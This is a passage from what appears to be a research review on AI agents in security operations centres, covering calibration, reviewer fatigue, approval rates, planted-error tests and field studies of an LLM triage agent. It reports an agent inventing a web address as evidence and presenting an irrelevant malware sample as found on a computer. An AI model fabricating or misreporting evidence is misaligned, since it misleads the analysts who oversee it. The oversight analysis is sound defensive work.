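| Raw score of at least 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated score of at least 9% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

The drop in missed attacks is very large, but calibration may explain little of it. The last rule changed both the scores and the threshold, and no run in the simulation applied the 9% threshold to raw scores. Lowering a threshold that far would catch more attacks with almost any scores. The last rule also included a safeguard to escalate highly uncertain alerts even if they fell below the threshold. The safeguard could never change a decision, because "highly uncertain" meant a score of 45–55%, well above 9%.

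The 70% rule represented analysts who trust a confident display too much. It did much worse than the 50% rule for the logistic regression but made almost no difference to missed attacks for the random forest. No real analysts took part, and Chowdhury and Tanvir left a planned 40-person study to future work. Their results therefore support choosing a threshold by cost but give no evidence about how people respond to calibrated scores.

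Calibration can also fail when an agent moves from a test to a live queue. Suppose an alert correctly scores 80% in a test where 18% of alerts are attacks. In a live queue where only 1% are attacks, equally strong evidence would justify a score of only about 16%. That is still high enough to isolate a laptop in the example, but far too low for the server.

### Review capacity

If one analyst receives 600 approval requests in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. Casoria and colleagues allow two minutes to triage a low-severity alert and another five to analyse it. They based these figures on their own experience and the opinion of senior practitioners, not on measured times. Even at two minutes each, 600 requests would take 20 hours, or two and a half full shifts.

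Sending a reviewer more requests can let more dangerous actions through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer let through 39% of the dangerous actions when sent all 125 test actions, and 22% when sent 72% of them. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the percentages don't describe any real SOC. Still, it seems right that routine requests use up attention that the dangerous ones need.

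An agent's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, which would be 784 and 592 reviews on 2,000 cases. A trial should therefore record how many cases the agent sends to people and how long the reviews take.

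### Residual error and the approval rate

If 5% of an agent's proposals are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes will still approve wrong actions equal to 1% of all proposals, or 6 in a shift with 600 requests. Reviewers who catch only 20% will approve 4%, or 24 wrong actions.

By the same arithmetic, a rising approval rate is weak evidence for promotion. For simplicity, the table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct proposal.

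| Proposals that are wrong | Mistakes that reviewers catch | Approval rate | Wrong actions that go ahead, as a share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 96% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 99% | 4% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 99% | 0.25% |

The approval rate can rise from 96% to 99% because the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes, or because tired reviewers miss more of them. The number of wrong actions approved falls to a quarter in the first case and quadruples in the second. If reviewers approved everything, any agent would have a 100% approval rate.

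Some promotion schemes rely on this kind of record anyway. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent advances in a skill when people correct few enough of its outputs, with an extra quality test where a validated one exists. The paper acknowledges the danger that reviewers become complacent.

An approval record is still useful if the team knows what share of mistakes its reviewers catch. After 300 approvals without a rejection, the team can say that reviewers catch a mistake in at most 1% of proposals. If they catch only one mistake in five, the agent's error rate could be as high as 5%, and the team would need 1,500 approvals without a rejection to support an upper limit of 1%. Taneja and Weber concede that their own method has a related weakness, because it records how the agent fails under review when the team needs to know how it fails without review.

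The catch rate also changes as the agent improves. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises baggage-screening research which found that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. If an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but its reviewers see fewer mistakes and so catch 50% of them instead of 80%, the wrong actions that reviewers miss still make up 1% of proposals. Asking reviewers how confident they feel won't show how many mistakes they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people who supervised a coding agent were often highly confident while they missed its hidden defects.

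There is a sound economic argument for dropping the approval step at some point. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on AI reviewers, counted a single check as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. A full review took 27 minutes, so it saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. In a SOC, a two-minute check that prevents a 100-minute lockout saves time when more than 2% of proposals are wrong, provided the reviewer always notices the error. If the reviewer notices only one error in five, the threshold rises to 10%. Poor review is therefore a reason not to rely on the approval step, but it is not evidence that the agent is ready to work without it.

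### Three ways to get better evidence

In a shadow run, the agent records what it would have done while analysts handle the same alerts as usual. The comparison is fair only if the analysts reach their verdicts without seeing the agent's, because automation bias can otherwise make them more likely to agree with it. Where they disagree, a third person should decide without knowing which verdict came from the agent. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents, similarly recommends that pilots use expected decisions that do not depend on the agent, set failure limits that everyone has agreed beforehand, and report shadow and live results separately. It presents these as tests still to be run.

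A shadow run gives the most direct estimate of how often the agent would be wrong on its own, but people still have to do all the work the agent is supposed to save. It also misses any mistake that the agent and the analyst both make, and it can't show what happens after an action, such as whether the attacker returns through another account.

**Planted wrong proposals.** The team mixes proposals it knows are wrong into the approval queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. This measures the catch rate, which a shadow run does not. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for the agents that AI companies use internally: the share of planted flaws that both automated monitors and people miss. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners this way. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, notifies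 the screener afterwards that it was a test, and records who misses too many.

Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among the 250 real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing security alerts, but the finding suggests that a SOC should plant errors like those its agent actually makes. Airports plant threats in X-ray images of baggage, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray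 Baggage Screening?*, note that these sometimes look artificial.

The catch rate from such a test is approximate. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted proposals, the true rate could be from about 66% to 90%. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes once the planting stops, because mistakes then become rarer. The team must also make sure that approving a planted proposal does nothing, because otherwise the test could lock somebody out.

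In an independent re-examination of closed cases, a different analyst investigates a sample of them using the original logs, without seeing the first verdict. It is also useful to record whether each defect was found during review, after review or in live use, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI companies. Many defects in the last two categories would suggest that the review is weak.

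Re-examination uses real cases and takes much less effort than repeating all the work, but a random sample is bad at finding missed attacks. In the base-rate example, the agent leaves 9,806 alerts alone, including five attacks. A random sample of 300 of these alerts would miss all five attacks about 86% of the time. The team would do better to check all 194 interventions and use staged attacks to test for misses.

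If another AI does the re-examination, it should work separately from the first. Tsegai and colleagues found that an agent reviewing its own verdicts corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones. In AIDA, a separate judging agent corrected 31 wrong verdicts and made no right ones wrong, though the designers were testing their own system.

These methods measure different things, so a team considering auto-remediation needs at least two of them. A blind shadow run estimates the agent's error rate before promotion. Planted proposals test whether the approval record is reliable evidence. Re-examination matters most after promotion, when there are no new approvals to count.

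### When the evidence expires

These calculations are valid only if future cases resemble those in the trial and the agent handles them the same way. A new model breaks the second condition, and a new prompt or tool can too. For example, an agent given access to a log it has never read may misjudge alerts it used to get right.

*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would replay stored test cases after such changes and demote the agent automatically if its results get worse. This is a good first check because a SOC could replay the 300 cases from its original trial on the day a new model arrives. But those cases contain only old attacks, and the team may have tuned the agent on them. The shadow run that follows can't be very short, because even 30 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%. The team should also remeasure its reviewers' catch rate, because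 a new model may make mistakes they haven't learned to recognise.

Evidence also becomes outdated when the network changes. A merger, for example, can make the scores less well calibrated by adding thousands of unfamiliar but harmless sign-ins. If a server takes on a critical job, *H* rises, and so does the threshold for acting alone, even though the agent is as accurate as before.

The 3/*n* rule treats cases as random draws, but an attacker who adapts can look for a case that the agent gets wrong and then repeat it. After 3,000 clean cases, an agent may still fail every time against a particular trick. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested a statistical gate designed for such attackers. The gate avoided false assurance only because it gave no assurance to any system, including the safe ones.

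A smaller SOC may not be able to collect enough evidence before it goes out of date. At one attack a day, a trial with 300 attacks takes ten months, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. The team can pool results with other organisations that use the same agent, or add staged attacks to its own trial, but neither fully represents the attacks it will face. If it still can't reach its target number of cases, the agent should stay in recommendation mode for the action being tested.

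## Controlled experiments on people who review alerts and machine advice

How well an approval step works depends on its reviewers' catch rate, which the calculations above assumed to be 80% or 20%. Controlled experiments can measure how well people review because the researchers know the right answers and decide what each person sees. Most participants in the experiments below were students or other stand-ins for SOC analysts, and most sessions lasted an hour or less. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how reviewers make mistakes than for predicting how often they will make them.

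### More false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who triage alerts. Fifty-two volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, many of them students, acted as junior analysts in 2019. Each judged 50 impossible-travel alerts, the same kind as in the Madrid and London example, and decided which to escalate to a senior analyst. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right. One person failed an attention check, which left 51 participants.

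| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Alerts judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole queue (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The fall from 80% to 33% is mostly the base-rate effect again, rather than worse judgement. If a reviewer escalated 80% of attacks and 25% of harmless alerts in both queues, attacks would make up 76% of escalations in the first queue and 34% in the second, which is close to the real results. The published averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of its harmless alerts and the second about 23%, so the second group was, if anything, slightly better at recognising harmless alerts.

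The 40% slowdown is harder to explain by arithmetic. Layman and Roden suggest that people put more effort into checking a system that is often wrong, or that the second group saw too few attacks to learn what one looks like. Harmless alerts may also take longer to judge than attacks, but to explain the whole gap, harmless alerts would have to take about 24 seconds each and attacks only 7 or 8.

The similar detection rates are weak evidence that false alarms do no harm. Each person in the second group saw only seven attacks and escalated 69% of them on average, compared with 78% in the first group. That difference could be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop. Layman and Roden cite an email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which people missed more malicious messages, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. In many SOC queues, the share of false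 alarms is closer to 99% than to the 86% in Layman and Roden's experiment.

The experiment was also too short to test alert fatigue. The two groups reported similar workloads and the same average confidence in their answers.

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes the test software and reports how many people judged each alert correctly. Everyone got the easiest alerts right, but only 16% of the second group got its hardest one right. Several alerts that the first group found difficult involved a traveller's phone connecting through its home country. The written guidance explained this near the end, where participants may have missed it.

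If the planted wrong proposals discussed earlier contain only obvious errors, a team will measure a high catch rate and learn little about whether reviewers catch subtle ones. It would do better to plant several kinds of error and calculate a catch rate for each.

### Help from an LLM

The Microsoft trials mentioned earlier found that an AI assistant made analysts faster. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested whether an assistant made people more accurate. They asked 24 people to pick out intrusions from records of network traffic. All 24 studied or researched cybersecurity, but none was a professional analyst. In a separate test, 34 people from more varied backgrounds sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones.

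| | Person alone | LLM alone | Person with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions caught | 59% | 50% | 75% |
| Intrusion verdicts that were right | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Phishing verdicts that were right | 73% | 60% | 77% |

In the intrusion task, people working with the LLM caught more attacks than people or the LLM did alone. They also raised some false alarms, while the LLM alone raised none. The gains in the phishing task were small, perhaps because most people already know what a suspicious email looks like.

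In the intrusion test, each person judged only two traffic records alone and two with help, and always did the unassisted ones first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The phishing test handled this better by having some participants start with the assistant. The intrusion test used GPT-4 and the phishing test used the much smaller Llama 2 7B, both of which are now old. A current model would probably give better advice, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

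Across both tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times, gave up a right answer for a wrong one 8 times, and ignored good advice and stayed wrong 14 times. The assistant did much more good than harm, but it had few chances to mislead anyone. In the intrusion task, only 13% of its answers were wrong, or six or seven over 48 sessions, and participants abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one five times. These numbers are tiny, but people seem to have had little defence against the assistant's wrong answers.

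In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the advice were almost five times as high when the LLM gave a definite verdict as when it hedged. In a SOC, an agent that writes "this account is compromised" may therefore get more approvals than one that writes "this account may be compromised", even with identical evidence. A team could reduce this effect by standardizing the wording of proposals and basing any expression of confidence on a calibrated score.

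In pilot tests, the assistants also tended to reinforce what participants already believed, so Tariq and colleagues instructed the assistants to form their own view and justify it from the data. A security agent could likewise agree too readily with an analyst who asks, "This is just the VPN, right?"

### How often wrong advice misleads people

Rates of automation bias are easy to misread because studies often divide by all the advice people received, including correct advice. If 95% of the advice is correct, a reviewer who follows every piece of wrong advice will have a rate of only 5%.

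Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, on a routine part of their work. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

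The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. On the 25% question, however, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. People abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), and corrected a mistake by following the AI in 29. Average error can therefore fall while decisions get worse, so a SOC should score its reviewers on what they approve and reject.

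The true chance of being misled could be higher or lower than 7%. It is higher if one counts only cases in which the pathologist had been right and the AI was wrong. It could be lower because people are inconsistent from one week to the next, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed the threshold even without the AI. No group repeated the task without the AI to measure this effect.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. Their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, but this could be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. The result for all assisted estimates is firmer. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). An analyst must either approve a lockout or reject it, so a small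 shift in reliance might leave most decisions unchanged and reverse a few close ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from an international survey. Participants had seconds to use three features of an aircraft, such as the shape of its tail, to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

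In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI a far bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. These people had no reason to switch, but the study counted them as following the advice only if they did. The trial counts suggest this because they are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. For example, 702 people with five easy rounds each, 45% of them with AI advice,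 would produce about 1,580 trials, and the reported total is 1,592.

The cadets' advantage is also hard to explain. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, cite military education and training with AI. But in their statistical model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when more people had used an AI system.

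Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) as when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). In the experiment, this label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The researchers see the difference as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to prefer a tested adviser in ordinary life. But an agent that has just passed a deployment gate has a similar label, so its promotion could make reviewers less careful.

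### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Experts may resist bad advice better than lay people because they can often judge the raw evidence themselves. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience. Going from under 5 years to over 15 would lower it by about 0.17, a useful reduction that still leaves plenty of room for error. People who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of independence.

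In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies and found contradictory results about automation bias, including among domain experts using systems that suggest one option to accept or reject, as recommendation mode does. They attribute the contradictions to vague task descriptions and too little testing with intended users.

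Part of the difficulty is that "expert" can mean several things. According to Layman and Roden, a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that knowing the particular network improved decisions about attacks more than general security expertise did. An experienced analyst in their first week at a company may not know that the sales team's VPN exits through London, and so might depend on the agent's account of a sign-in from London as much as a novice would.

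These experiments don't show how an expert performs at the end of a long shift. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, and the intrusion task with GPT-4 took an hour. The pathologists worked against a ten-second countdown, but Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, and a countdown may not have the same effect. Eight hours of approval requests could tire even a reviewer who has enough time for each one.

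Fatigue might affect reviewers in opposite ways. Ziadeh and Knoche describe overloaded users who accept the AI's advice to save effort and others who stop using it, and they say nobody yet understands why users react differently. In a SOC, the first reaction would let wrong actions through, and the second would leave urgent proposals waiting while an attacker works.

A team can investigate this itself by planting wrong proposals in the first two and last two hours of a shift. If the true catch rate fell from 80% to 60% between the two periods, about 80 planted proposals in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The team would have to pool results from many shifts, because planting that many in one shift would make errors unrealistically common.

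### Remedies and what they cost

In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested a structured process for reviewing alerts on working analysts. They wrote the process with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, dividing its 13 steps into four stages. The analyst first checks whether the alert is relevant to the customer, then looks for related alerts, examines the affected computer and its traffic, and finally looks for evidence that the attack succeeded. The analyst then decides the verdict.

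Ten newly hired junior analysts took part, five with the process and five without. Each judged 80 alerts, 20 of which had a reference answer.

| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on alerts that deserved escalation | 39 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| Correct on alerts that did not | 53 of 56 | 53 of 56 |
| Correct overall | 92% | 82% |

The process cut the share of missed alerts from 34% to 11% without causing more false escalations. (The paper's claim that analysts became 2.5 times more likely to be accurate matches the ratio of the odds, 92 to 8 against 82 to 18. The probability of a correct answer rose by about an eighth.)

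The result is promising, but the experiment was small. Assignment was not random, because the first five recruits received the process and the next five did not. Two of the analysts without it made 9 of that group's 15 misses. The senior analyst who supplied the reference answers did so without seeing the participants' verdicts, but also appears to have helped design the process, so analysts who learned it may partly have learned to think like the person whose answers they were marked against.

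The process also takes time. Kersten and colleagues allowed about ten minutes per alert, and at that rate the 600 approval requests in the earlier example would take 100 hours. A SOC could reserve the full check for actions that would do serious harm if wrong, such as disabling an account that runs a critical service. The agent could save some of that time by collecting the original records for each step. The Eindhoven analysts received no AI advice, so the experiment did not test whether the process protects people against automation bias.

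**Deciding first.** A reviewer can also commit to an answer before seeing the agent's. Everyone in the West Point comparison did this, so the comparison can't show how much it helped. The pathology experiment gives some reason for caution, because participants had made their own estimates two weeks earlier but still gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own in their final estimates (0.44 against 0.55).

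At the seven minutes that Casoria and colleagues allow for a low-severity alert, SOC analysts would need 70 hours to investigate 600 proposals without seeing the agent's conclusions, or three and a half hours to investigate a random one in twenty. The sample would directly protect only those 30 decisions, but it would also serve as a small, permanent shadow run.

**Easier verification.** At West Point, error rates were relatively low in rounds where people could check the advice at a glance against a picture guide. Checking a security proposal may require opening another tool and writing a query. An agent could make this easier by showing the relevant log entry, or a screenshot of it, beside each claim. In the Madrid and London example, the approval screen should show the registration of a new authenticator app, with its time and location, even if the agent classifies it as harmless.

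Longer explanations are a less reliable remedy. Ziadeh and Knoche found that showing evidence against a recommendation made people consider it for longer in some studies but only added to their workload in others. Information about a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the best designs prompt people to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

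**Keeping reviewers alert as the agent improves.** A review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Planting wrong proposals in the queue gives reviewers errors to find without making the agent worse, and it helped students in the letter-search experiment described earlier. Adding 30 planted proposals to a queue of 600 would take an extra hour at two minutes per review.

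None of these experiments asked SOC analysts to approve or reject an agent's containment proposals. That decision differs from triage because it has no safe default. A participant in Layman and Roden's experiment reported escalating many doubtful alerts so that no threat would go unnoticed. At worst, this would have wasted a senior analyst's time. But when an analyst is unsure about a proposed lockout, either approving or rejecting it can do serious harm.

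A direct test could use recorded incidents and a copy of the approval screen. Researchers would change some proposals so that the agent names the wrong account or recommends an unnecessary action. They would randomly assign each analyst to see either the evidence or the verdict first. They would need to run the test over whole shifts, count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately, and record how long each decision takes.

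## Field studies of AI agents in working security teams

Unlike the experiments above, field studies follow analysts through their ordinary work, usually without anyone knowing for certain which alerts were attacks. Three recent studies followed security teams as they started using LLMs, and one compared an agent's drafts with the reports analysts filed.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large American university. Two PhD students joined as entry-level analysts, learned the job, and built an agent to do its most tedious parts. Other analysts could use the agent during the last four months. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work, so no vendor had an obvious stake in the result, but the people who built the agent also evaluated it.

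### A read-only agent

The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. A typical ticket (the record of an alert and how the team handled it) involves a campus computer that contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst looks up that address in reputation services such as VirusTotal, then searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it. Because internal addresses are reassigned, the analyst checks another log to see which device held that one at the time, then finds the device's owner in a register.

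The researchers used an agent because each search depends on the result of the one before. The agent follows a design known as ReAct, alternating between reasoning about what information is missing and calling a tool to find it, until it can draft a report. The draft follows the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, the evidence and a recommendation. The analyst can file, edit or ignore the draft, ask questions, or rerun the investigation.

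The agent can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so it can't close a ticket, disable an account or write its own commands. The model runs on a machine inside the SOC, so the names and addresses of people on campus stay there. For most of the study the model was GLM-4.7-Flash, which is small enough to run on a single machine. A stronger model might have produced different drafts.

By its permissions, this agent is in read-only mode. Its drafts recommend actions, but accepting a recommendation only puts words in a ticket.

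An earlier test shows why that limit was sensible. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an alert for a possible SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database through a website. The agent relied on the alert's wording and the sender's poor reputation, called the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the host. A researcher then told it to inspect the traffic. Someone had requested an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, which the detection rule had wrongly matched as a database function. In auto-remediation mode, the agent could have taken a university web server offline because of this false alarm.

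The main study covers 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts used the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The SOC's managers gave access only to experienced analysts, because those analysts were less likely to miss errors in a draft. Analysts chose whether to use the agent and which tickets to give it.

Two researchers compared each draft with the filed report using a list of 30 codes, such as "text used verbatim". After using 30 tickets to settle the list, they coded the other 78 independently and agreed on 99% of decisions. The record of what analysts did with the drafts is therefore quite reliable, but we can't tell from it whether the analysts were right.

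### What analysts kept and what they cut

Analysts kept at least some of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%).

The first figure includes partial use. Analysts filed the agent's text essentially unchanged in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63, and wrote their own report in 10. In 20 of the 63 partial cases, they kept the agent's analysis and evidence and removed only the recommendation.

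The other two figures hide a large difference between types of verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept the verdict | Analyst struck out the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

(Banstola and colleagues don't state the 38 and the 22 in the third column, but both follow from their other counts.)

Tickets with a benign verdict have no recommended action to reject. Among the other tickets, analysts rejected 34 of 70 recommendations and changed about half of the verdicts. An agent whose proposals were rejected this often would be a poor candidate for acting alone, even though the overall 69% looks respectable.

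Many of the rejections came from analysts' knowledge of their own network. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain tickets as benign and deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from the reports. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule that detects Cloudflare tunnels, which let someone reach a computer on a private network from outside. Attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students on a university network often set them up for their own projects. The agent could not look up how common this was, so it did not give a verdict.

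The analysts were probably right about most of these tickets. But the fact that tunnels are usually harmless doesn't show that a particular one is, and the paper reports no later check of the 15 tickets. Even if a check had found no attacks among them, up to 18% of such alerts could still be attacks, by the earlier formula for trials with no mistakes. An attacker who used the same kind of tunnel would also benefit if analysts routinely closed these alerts.

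Analysts removed ten recommendations from tickets with malicious verdicts. Two of the ten were unnecessary because someone had already disabled the user's account or the network had already dropped the traffic. In the other eight tickets, the analyst also lowered the verdict.

Banstola and colleagues found no case in which an analyst added an action that the agent had not proposed, although analysts did raise two uncertain verdicts to malicious. However, an analyst told the agent to "change the report to block trycloudflare", the domain that these tunnels use, and an action requested this way might appear in the record as the agent's own proposal. Still, almost all the overrides reduced the response. That could be good judgement in a queue full of false alarms, or it could be partly because "no action" is the easiest way to finish a ticket.

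### Disagreements and errors

In all seven tickets where the agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts, the agent had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

The researchers considered one of the seven a clear error by the agent. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to one malware sample as background reading. The agent reported the sample as if it had been found on the computer, although it also wrote in its draft that it had found no matching process there.

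They treated the other six as judgement calls. In four of these, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that looked like an attacker's commands. The sending addresses belonged to Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services and had clean reputations. The agent called the traffic malicious because of its content, but the analysts called it benign because the firewall had dropped it.

Both could be correct, since a blocked attack is still an attack and may need no further action. The SOC's three-way verdict combines the question of whether there was an attack with the question of whether anyone needs to respond. A team that wants to measure an agent's accuracy should record the two answers separately. Otherwise it will count some correct detections as false alarms.

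The most worrying error was on one of the tunnel tickets, where the agent made up a web address and named it as suspicious. The address fitted the pattern described in the alert but appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from real evidence, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address came from.

The coders found one such fabrication in 108 tickets, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. They could check for fabrications because they had the raw search results to compare with the drafts. The agent also made two invalid tool calls, which were much less dangerous because they produced visible errors. On 12 tickets, its searches failed to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst added the missing information by hand.

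### Evidence that an analyst can check

The agent's first version described its search results in text. The text was accurate, but analysts didn't want to use it. They normally attached screenshots from VirusTotal, the SIEM and other tools to their reports, and one insisted on repeating the agent's searches by hand. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three of the tickets in the study.

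On 28 May the researchers added a feature that opens the page behind each search in a browser and saves a screenshot. The language model handles only text, so it can invent a search result in writing but cannot produce a screenshot. Analysts used the agent on 105 more tickets by the end of July and kept at least some of its screenshots in 95 of them. Use rose from near zero to 48% of the SOC's tickets over the last four weeks of tracking.

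There were only three tickets before the change, so the comparison can't show how much the screenshots contributed. Analysts were also becoming more familiar with the agent and writing their own instructions for it, and the researchers introduced a new default report layout in July. The analysts' initial refusal is better evidence than the before-and-after numbers, because they had accurate text and still wanted to see the source.

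Banstola and colleagues use "verifiability" to mean that an analyst can confirm a claim without redoing the work behind it. Verifiability seems nearly necessary for useful review. If checking a draft takes as long as investigating the alert, the analyst must either repeat the investigation or trust the draft, and analysts with a long queue will be more inclined to trust it.

A screenshot shows only that a page contained certain information, though, not that the information is relevant. In the malware error, the agent had looked up the sample on VirusTotal, so a genuine screenshot would have shown an alarming result that was irrelevant to the computer in question.

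It is also hard to verify that nothing is missing. An empty search may only mean that the agent searched the wrong log or the wrong hour, but in the replayed company logs described earlier, Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated it as a reason to dismiss an alert. When searches around a real attack returned no records, four of the five common agent designs they studied dismissed at least 88% of the alerts.

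Screenshots can help if they show the search as well as the result. One university analyst saw a Microsoft Defender screenshot with no results and told the agent that it had found nothing because its search covered only one log. A good approval screen would therefore list every search the agent ran, including those that found nothing, with the logs and times each covered. It would also show which of the usual checks the agent had skipped.

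For 51 of the 108 tickets, analysts filed reports with at least one added image that the agent had not captured, so they had probably checked another source themselves. They may have done the same on other tickets without saving an image.

### How well the analysts reviewed the drafts

Banstola and colleagues suggest that their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts questioned the agent, changed its verdicts and removed its recommendations. This is evidence that experienced people can use an agent's research without accepting its judgement.

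But we can't tell from the study what share of the agent's mistakes the analysts caught. The researchers examined the seven opposite verdicts because the analysts had disagreed with the agent. If an analyst had agreed with a wrong verdict, the researchers would have counted the ticket as a match.

The 38 benign verdicts are the biggest gap in the evidence. Analysts accepted every one, and nobody reinvestigated those tickets without seeing the agent's answer. If the agent dismissed a real attack and the analyst agreed, the records would look the same as if the verdict had been correct. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worry about this kind of failure.

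Missed attacks are a plausible problem for this type of agent. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the five common designs, including ReAct, missed 40% to 70% of attack alerts. Nearly all of those alerts were for web-server probes, so the rates may be very different for a university's tickets.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Strong models sorted real from false alerts well on two small sets totalling 135 alerts. According to Tsegai and colleagues, that benchmark gives the agent a selected recording of network traffic to analyse, whereas theirs makes the agent find its own evidence. The difference in results suggests that choosing what to look for may be harder for these agents than interpreting the evidence, although the two tests also used different alerts.

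There may also have been almost no attacks to miss. Analysts closed 71 of the 108 tickets as benign. If each of those had a 1% chance of being an attack, there would be about an even chance that none of them was. Even if an independent re-examination found no attacks, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 4%. The re-examination would still be worth doing, because the tickets and search results already exist.

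Several features of the study probably made the review better than it would be elsewhere:

- The analysts were experienced and knew the network, so they could recognise an ordinary student tunnel.
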